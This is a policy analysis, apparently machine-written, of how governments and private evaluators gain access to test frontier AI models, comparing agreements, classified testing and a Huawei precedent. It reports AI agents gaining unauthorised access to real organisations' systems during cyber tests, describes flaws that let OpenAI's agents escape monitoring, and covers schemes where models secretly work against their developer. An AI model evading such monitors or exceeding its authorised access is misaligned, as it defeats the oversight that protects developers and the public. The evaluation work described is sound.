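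The party that runs the test is best placed to contain it, because it can cut the connection, but it can only prepare for behaviour it knows about. Days after the incident, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A public body testing the same company's models needs to hear about such cases as soon as the developer does. An access agreement could require the developer to report them within a set number of hours.

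In Anthropic's three cases, someone else supplied the test environment, and Anthropic blamed misconfiguration. OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a real website after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. OpenAI says the model believed the website was part of the simulation.

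Irregular later found that one problem in a single test scenario had caused the cases its customers disclosed, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Sharing a test environment saves each user from building one, but one mistake in it can affect several developers. A public body that used the same environment would be exposed to the mistake too.

The SC Media commentary recommends that contracts cover faults discovered after testing ends. If an evaluator learns three months later that its environment was faulty, the customer should be able to find out whether its own tests used the faulty configuration. This requires a record of the version and settings used for every run. A public body would want the same right against a developer, which might discover months later that it had provided the wrong checkpoint or left a filter on.

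American guidance gives most of the practical duties to the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. On 16 October, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the operator should restrict the agent's network access to an approved list, have a policy for shutting the agent down and check that the containment works before restarting it.

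A public body using a developer's model could do all of that. But the guidance also calls for preserving the model's weights as far as an investigation needs them, and a public body that uses the model through an API doesn't have the weights. Only the developer can preserve them, so the access agreement should require it to do so.

None of this determines who would pay for damage, and the published memoranda have no clause on it. GitHub, the software platform on which the agents acted, confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service. UK AISI helped GitHub remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Nobody has reported any damage, so no victim seems to have had reason to find out whether UK AISI or the developer would be liable.

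### METR's reviews and the pilot at OpenAI

Private evaluators have revealed more about their access terms than public bodies have. Those terms may be a rough guide to what public bodies get, since both groups do some of the same work. UK AISI, for example, has a team that tests the systems companies use to monitor their own agents.

METR announced in March 2026 that one of its staff members had spent three weeks working on Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. That month METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version. METR judged the redactions against four criteria and tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see.

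In another exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The resulting assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that, except where METR noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals almost no confidential information and lets readers judge how much to trust a redacted report.

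METR (2026) also published criticism in May, when it judged that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. This is some evidence against the worry that evaluators who depend on a developer for access will go easy on it. However, criticising an argument may lose an evaluator less goodwill than exposing a dangerous product.

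OpenAI went further in a pilot with METR and Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each group sent one researcher. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff, and their task was to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes their main findings:

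- A flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.
- Another weakness could have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents act with the full permissions of the person using them.

The researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Up to a quarter may therefore have gone unmonitored even when everything worked. An outsider who could only send questions to a model would have had little chance of discovering this, because it concerns how OpenAI set up its own computers.

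OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that they could not independently disclose the redactions. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the two said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system.

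OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators did not verify the repairs. The findings also cover the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the pilot, so a reader in October could not tell from the summary how well it worked by then.

### Anthropic's three tiers

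On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact their reports. They can challenge the redactions in public. The highest tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights, and its evaluators work much like employees.

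According to Reuters, six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI.

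Most of the exclusions seem reasonable, but excluding architecture may cause problems. A model's architecture can affect how much of its thinking appears in its written reasoning, and therefore how far anyone can rely on monitoring that reasoning. METR might need architectural details to judge whether Anthropic's monitoring works. It could at least report that it had no access to them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Expanding access in stages lets both sides build trust, but it adds to the pressure on the evaluator to be lenient. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier.

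Anthropic compared METR's position to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while an examiner works for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The evaluators can use unreleased checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's broader pledge.

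Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against the company. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing the computing power for Apollo's own tests.

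Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for information to be removed simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo redacts something, it can explain how that affects its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of mistakes and rumors. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that an employee has talked, and in a small team it might be easy to guess who. Employees who understand this may say less than they would in a private interview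 of the kind METR has proposed.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will use checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour during training and tests, and the run's monitoring records to look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of the monitoring system, which could show whether the repairs from the summer pilot worked.

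Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying Goodfire makes it an awkward choice of independent assessor.

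### The private evaluators' terms compared

| Arrangement | Systems open | Staff they may question | Payment | Redaction | Right to disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's premises | Some technical staff | METR takes none; unclear for Redwood | OpenAI could redact the public summary | No |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication | Unclear |
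| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than in the lowest tier | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed, but publication needs no approval | Yes |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | METR takes none | Only in narrowly defined categories | Yes |
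| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Researchers who can provide context, with limits on publishing what they say | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, with an explanation of their effect |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, METR and Transluce, November 2026 | Depends on the assessment | Researchers and engineers responsible for the work | METR takes none; unclear for the others | Unclear | Unclear |

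Payment terms are the hardest to compare because they are unclear for every evaluator except METR. If OpenAI pays Goodfire for help with its training runs, which would be ordinary business, readers would need to know that before treating Goodfire's publications as an independent assessment.

The pilot gave the evaluators deeper access than METR had in the spring exercise with four companies, but a weaker right to tell the public what was missing. Anthropic's arrangement with METR combines the deepest access in the table with the right to challenge redactions publicly, so deeper access does not seem to require evaluators to give up openness.

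### The dispute over publication

The terms announced in October followed the dispute over how far developers could control what outside reviewers published. The companies feared that published reports might leak information and that evaluators might later take what they had learned to a rival. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that evaluators and researchers feared the leading developers could gain too much influence over supposedly independent reviews by controlling both publication and access.

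Reuters based its account of the talks on anonymous sources familiar with them, one of whom said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. The published terms are better evidence of what the parties agreed to.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only certain kinds of information, whereas OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact anything confidential. That covers much more, since a company can treat almost all of its internal work as confidential. Apollo's protection is that it can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. This discourages heavy redaction if OpenAI cares about the embarrassment. Otherwise the public may get a conclusion with most of its evidence missing. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

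The leaks that developers fear can harm the public as well as the company. A full description of how to evade OpenAI's monitoring would help anyone trying to make its agents misbehave, so METR and Redwood had good reason to leave the details out of their summary. Preventing them from disclosing that OpenAI had removed something is harder to justify, because revealing only that a redaction exists and its general subject would seldom help an attacker.

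A public body's own government can also pressure it not to publish, in which case a developer's generous publication terms are of little use. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The following month, UK AISI published a preliminary assessment, made jointly with CAISI, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The instruction may not have covered assessments like this one, or UK AISI may have been free to publish what CAISI could not.

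UK AISI has been freer to publish. It released its findings on the Mythos preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, much faster than METR and Redwood could publish on OpenAI's monitoring. The cases aren't quite comparable, because a test of a model's capabilities reveals less about a company than a study of its internal code.

### Selection and authority

These cases are few and probably skewed toward successes. Outsiders know the details of only a few of CAISI's evaluations. Most published accounts of work on developers' systems describe a flaw that testers found and the company fixed. A developer has little reason to announce that it ignored a warning, and a tester who was refused access may keep quiet in the hope of getting access to the next model. The cases therefore can't show how often outside testing leads to a fix.

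The parties to the agreements wrote most of the accounts. OpenAI, for example, reported how quickly it fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI investigated its own incident. Press coverage mostly repeats these statements. Two accounts of the same events can disagree even on simple matters, such as who first thought a flaw was harmless.

Private evaluators have no public authority. METR can publish a warning about a model, but it can't demand a document that Anthropic withholds, order OpenAI to repair its monitoring or stop a release. The developers also chose which evaluators to admit. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders into their internal systems and continued to operate, which is evidence that deep access is practical. A public body could cite these arrangements as precedents when it asks for similar access, though a company may hesitate to give a government the same access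 as a nonprofit because a government can fine it.

UK AISI is a government body but still depends on consent, including the White House's. Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

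## Classified material

Private evaluators such as METR can study a developer's systems in depth, but they lack the state secrets about weapons and cyberattacks that a public body can bring to a test. A laboratory that designs nuclear warheads knows which steps are hard to work out and can tell whether a chatbot has got one right. An intelligence agency may know unpublished ways of breaking into computers. Neither can simply send this knowledge to a developer, because most of the developer's staff lack security clearances.

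The developer also keeps its weights, training methods and reduced-safeguard versions secret. A serious test of whether a model could help build a weapon may require the government's questions and the developer's unfiltered model to be in the same place, in which case one side has to trust the other with material it would rather keep secret.

Even the grades given to a model's answers can be classified. If a weapons scientist tells a developer which of a model's ten answers is correct, the developer learns something about weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. In principle, a model trained only on public textbooks could therefore produce classified information on an ordinary company computer. It is unclear how far the courts would uphold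 this rule. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere.

### Three ways to combine the secrets

The developer can bring its model into a classified environment, meaning premises and computers approved for government secrets and usually cut off from the internet. CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers allow for this. The developer never sees the questions or the answers, and the model cannot send anything out. But the developer has to leave a copy of the model, its most valuable file, on machines it doesn't control. The testers work without the developer's engineers and often without the tools and filters that surround the model in real use. If they train the model on secret material to see what it can do, that copy becomes classified and they can't return it to the developer.

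This arrangement also makes it hard to fix the problems that testers find, because they can tell the developer that the model failed but may not be able to say on which question or why.

Clearing some of the developer's staff helps with that problem. The government investigates each person's history, finances and foreign contacts, which can take months, and then lets them see what their work requires. A cleared engineer can sit with the testers, notice that a poor score comes from a badly written prompt, and help design the repair. But American clearances normally go only to citizens, and American developers employ many noncitizens as researchers. The engineer also can't explain the repair to uncleared colleagues, who may undo it by accident in the next version. And the government has to accept that people who know its secrets work for a company and may later join a rival.

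The third possibility is to turn classified knowledge into an unclassified or less highly classified product, such as a test, a list of warning signs or a filter. The developer can then use it without a classified room. The product may still reveal some of the classified knowledge, since a reader can infer from a list of forbidden topics which ones matter. Officials therefore leave out the most revealing details, which makes the product less precise.

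Much testing requires no classified information. DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale built with CAISI, is private but not classified. FedScoop reports that Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use for a question. A developer can act on that finding without any staff who hold a security clearance.

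Secure enclaves could in theory let each side keep its secrets from the other, but the trials so far have not involved government secrets.

### The nuclear classifier

The best-known attempt to use classified knowledge in this way began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads, started working with Anthropic. The NNSA used two of the three arrangements, one after the other.

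Anthropic deployed a version of Claude in a top-secret environment, where NNSA specialists tried to get it to reveal information useful for making nuclear weapons. Wired reported in October 2025 that the model ran on Amazon servers already approved for top-secret government work. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published what the specialists found.

Next, the two built a classifier, a program that reads a conversation with Claude and labels it as worrying or harmless. Anthropic described the procedure in August 2025:

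1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's technical staff.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a working classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
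4. The NNSA compared the classifier's labels with the labels its own experts expected, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier where they disagreed.

The NNSA thus lent Anthropic its knowledge of what someone trying to build a weapon might ask about, and never had to explain how to build one. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show customers' conversations to the government either.

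Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests, catching 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones. These are good results, but a few hundred prompts are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, for example, flagging none of them is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, if Claude had a million harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones but also flag 30,000 of the others. Somebody would have to sort through all the flagged conversations, of which only about one in 300 would be dangerous.

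When Anthropic started using the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic reviewed summaries of groups of related conversations, which showed that the flagged ones were harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own red team, who were sending harmful prompts and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, because the red team had not written its questions to fit the NNSA's list.

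The classifier has other limits. It can recognise only what the list covers, and Anthropic wrote the test prompts with the same list in mind, so the test provides little evidence of how the classifier handles dangers that the NNSA left out, whether by oversight or because they were too secret to include. A patient user might split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. The classifier screens only conversations that pass through Anthropic's servers, so it would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic shared the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but a developer that publishes its weights can't make other people run a classifier.

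Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection in Wired. If Claude had not learned sensitive nuclear material in training, its failure to reveal any would be weak evidence that the NNSA's questioning was thorough. Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know what Claude had learned or what the NNSA asked. Her objection applies mainly to the secret test of the model, and the classifier could still be a useful precaution against later, more capable models.

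### The TRAINS Taskforce

The NNSA worked with one developer on one subject. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a standing group to do this kind of work across the government. Its founding members came from the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce was to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

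Each member was meant to contribute its specialists, equipment and secrets, and the members would develop tests together and run joint exercises in which they attacked models. A developer therefore doesn't have to negotiate with every agency separately, and CAISI, which has a small staff and leads mostly unclassified work, doesn't need to employ its own weapons designers.

This way of working continued after the change of administration. In its 2025 statement refounding the institute as CAISI, the Commerce Department told it to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies, and the May 2026 agreements name the taskforce. But almost nothing is public about what the taskforce has tested, how often it meets or how it settles disagreements when a civilian agency wants to tell developers what it found and an intelligence agency doesn't.

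### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the White House gave the intelligence agencies a more central role in this work. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and one section of it covers access to models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

That section first requires a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and related skills. The order gave the job jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with a deadline of 60 days, though press accounts often describe the benchmark as the NSA's. The three must consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, among others. This reverses the arrangement in the TRAINS Taskforce, which a NIST body chaired and the NSA joined as a member.

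The NSA may well dominate in practice. The Treasury is not known for testing AI models. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials to the administration's cuts and forced departures, and that it has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

The benchmark is meant to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting several other officials. The order's wording leaves it somewhat unclear what the director determines. Read strictly, it is the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists understands the director to decide on individual models as well, and it is hard to see who else would. The order does not otherwise define the term, so its meaning depends on a secret test.

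The order considers only a model's cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

Second, the three agencies must design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
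- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, who have it before the public does. The government could therefore start examining the model well over a month before anyone can buy it. Several news reports wrongly describe the period as the 30 days before public release. Because the wording is "up to" 30 days, a developer that offered only a week would still comply.

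The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves the details of those requirements to the framework. The published British memoranda do not cover these subjects.

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly opposed the original 90 days, said that 30 days would let developers take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. If he is right, the government will run its tests while the developer finishes preparing for release, and the version it tests may still be changing.

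### Voluntary access and licensing

The last part of the section provides that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't use this section of the order as their authority to require a licence, but Congress could still create such a requirement, and agencies keep any powers they have from elsewhere. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* says the clause explicitly forbids that approach, which is slightly broader than the wording.

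Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that only half the scheme is voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but the NSA can still label the model through a test that the developer can neither see nor contest. Breaking Defense also says that developers can't opt out of the assessment. This objection is fair for released models, which the NSA can test as any customer could. It is weaker for unreleased models, because the NSA can't test them unless someone gives it access.

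Koopman's objection also depends on the label doing harm. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but the administration acted outside the framework the same month. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that it forced Anthropic to disable a new model on security grounds. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the order alongside that episode and its effect on companies' compliance. After seeing a rival forced to disable a model, a developer may volunteer for a review it would otherwise have declined, or may hesitate to show the government anything alarming.

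### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

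Little more became public that autumn. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but he did not name the companies taking part. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including who has access to the framework.

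A lawsuit may make some of it public. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The suit seeks to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports the suspicion that the administration could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. There is no public evidence of that, though the suspicion is hard to dispel while the rules are secret.

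The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records and companies' confidential business information. Protect Democracy is therefore very unlikely to get the benchmark or the details of any model. It is more likely to get the procedural parts, such as who decides what and when.

### CAISI's public reports

The administration also limited what CAISI could publish. Accounts of this are based on a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026, which relied on unnamed sources, and have become more definite with repetition. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the agencies put the executive order into effect. Concern was growing that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks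 or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and sharing its results within the government.

The White House did not confirm or deny the instruction. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal's sources also described a dispute within the administration, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Someone on the losing side of that dispute would have had a motive to talk to a reporter, so a second source would be useful, although the motive alone is no reason to disbelieve the story.

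Members of Congress from both parties treated the report as credible. The Journal had described a pause in publication, but a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) refers to a direction to "cease" publication. Budd, a Republican, accepts that foreign adversaries might steal technology or poison data, and he praises the NSA's expertise. But he asks for CAISI's research to be public "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it and because its work on the Chinese company DeepSeek warned businesses away from unsafe models.

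Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August to ask why CAISI had been "blocked" from publishing and why documentation on the testing agreements had disappeared. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* had reported that the department removed its page about the May agreements.

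The halt was not total. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's own website in July, so CAISI did not have to leave publication to UK AISI. The most likely explanation is that the instruction mainly concerned American models, or that officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. Both would fit the administration's interests, since a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses reveals no American company's secrets and may win American companies customers. But this is a guess, because nobody has published the instruction.

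CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 illustrates what readers lose when such work stays secret. The report separates CAISI's own results from those the developer reported, compares the model with earlier American and Chinese ones, and describes the tests, set-up and statistical method in appendices, so a reader who doubts a number can find out where it came from.

### For and against secrecy

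There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published questions. A test of cyberattack may also include methods that the NSA uses or flaws that nobody has yet repaired, and publishing these would help attackers. Criminals could use detailed results to choose which model to try first and for what. And a developer that expects its model's weaknesses to appear in a government report will be slower to volunteer its next model.

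This is a weak argument for keeping the framework secret. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. If the framework also contains sensitive material, the government could remove it and publish the rest.

The most serious criticism is still that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The agency is also a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that wants to use a powerful hacking model may see its dangers clearly, but it may also be reluctant to annoy the company that supplies it. There is no sign that this has affected any decision, but the decisions are secret, so outsiders probably wouldn't see it if it had.

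The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, as a second set of experts to assess models. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The research centres already have secure premises and cleared staff, and restrictions on their outside work mean that developers don't fund them. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and money. A bigger weakness is that the centres depend on the defence agencies whose work they would be checking. They would be good at catching honest mistakes but less likely to challenge a policy that their sponsor wanted. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. That is easier to do and harder to object to, because early access to a leading model is valuable and the government would be helping to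 decide who gets it.

Allied governments worry instead that the framework may stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question. The administration had reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from UK AISI and then relented, and without the text nobody can tell whether the framework allows it to ask again. Even a friendly government can receive classified test results only if the two sides have agreed how to protect each other's secrets, as NATO and the European Union did in 2003 before the EU borrowed NATO's assets. An institute without such an agreement might be able to test a model but not learn what the NSA had already found.

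### What outsiders can find out

If an American developer releases a powerful new model and neither the company nor the government mentions a review, outsiders cannot tell which of three things happened. The company may never have offered the model for review, the NSA may have tested it and found it below the threshold, or the NSA may have designated it a covered frontier model and used its 30 days before the release went ahead. The first would be worrying, the second reassuring, and the third could be either, depending on what the agency found and whether the company fixed it.

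The executive order directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require anyone to publish a result, name a participant or count the models tested. A developer can announce that it took part, and has a reason to if the review went well, but a company's silence is harder to interpret.

Tests by other bodies are a partial check. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulated networks, so readers have some idea of how well that model can hack, regardless of what the NSA concluded. If the US government published only the names of the models it had designated, after their release, outsiders could compare the list with such public tests. If a model did very well in UK AISI's tests but was missing from the American list, outsiders would have reason to question the threshold. Publishing the list would reveal no attack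 methods or trade secrets. It might steer a few criminals towards the models on it, but they could get much the same information from the developers' announcements.

Only people with clearances can judge whether the secret test is any good. Congressional committees and the agencies' inspectors general have cleared staff and can ask for the records. They could report publicly, without describing any questions, on whether the NSA had followed its own procedure, but they would need their own technical staff to tell whether the questions were the right ones.

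## Regulators that relied on a company's own testing

Governments relied on companies to help test the companies' own products long before advanced AI existed. Two of these arrangements have a detailed public record. British intelligence officials examined Chinese telecoms equipment through a laboratory owned by its manufacturer. The US aviation regulator lets aircraft makers' employees approve parts of their employers' designs.

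A regulator in this position can depend on the company in four ways:

- It depends on the company's skill if its own staff could not run the tests or judge the results.
- It depends on the company's choices if it sees only what the company decides to show.
- It depends on the company's money if the company pays for the laboratory or the testers.
- It depends on the company's willingness to continue if the company, or the company's own government, can end the arrangement.

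These problems don't always occur together. A well-funded institute with plenty of experts may still receive the wrong file, and a laboratory that depends on a company for funding may still produce harsh findings about it, as the British one did.

### A laboratory owned by Huawei

By 2010 British phone companies were using a lot of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the government worried about its use in critical networks. That November Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the government. The centre's staff examined Huawei's products, including their source code, for weaknesses an attacker could use.

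The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how Huawei and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, divided control of the centre. Huawei owned the centre, and the two agreed on its annual budget. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, approved each year's programme of tests, and GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. The centre had 39 employees at the end of 2020, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it.

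The Oversight Board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments and phone companies. They worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle a disagreement. The members approved the annual reports unanimously, so Huawei's executives agreed to publish very damaging statements about their company.

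Every year the board commissioned Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors had security clearances. They looked at the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and at whether Huawei supplied what the centre asked for. They did not assess the quality of the tests, which the NCSC reviewed separately. The board also excluded from the audit whether the arrangement was a sensible way to govern the testing of Huawei's equipment.

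The auditors reported four lapses for 2020. Two of them, missed planning meetings and a late security clearance, were largely due to the pandemic. The other two had more to do with Huawei, the company the centre was examining. The centre's managing director drew his authority over money and staff from a letter signed by Huawei, which expired on 20 December before Huawei had issued a new one. Of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested that year, Huawei delivered six after the agreed deadline, and the auditors had reported similar delays before. The board concluded that none of this had harmed the centre's work.

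### What the centre found

The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *2016 Annual Report* that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. It withdrew that assurance over the next two years, partly because of what Huawei had been sending the centre.

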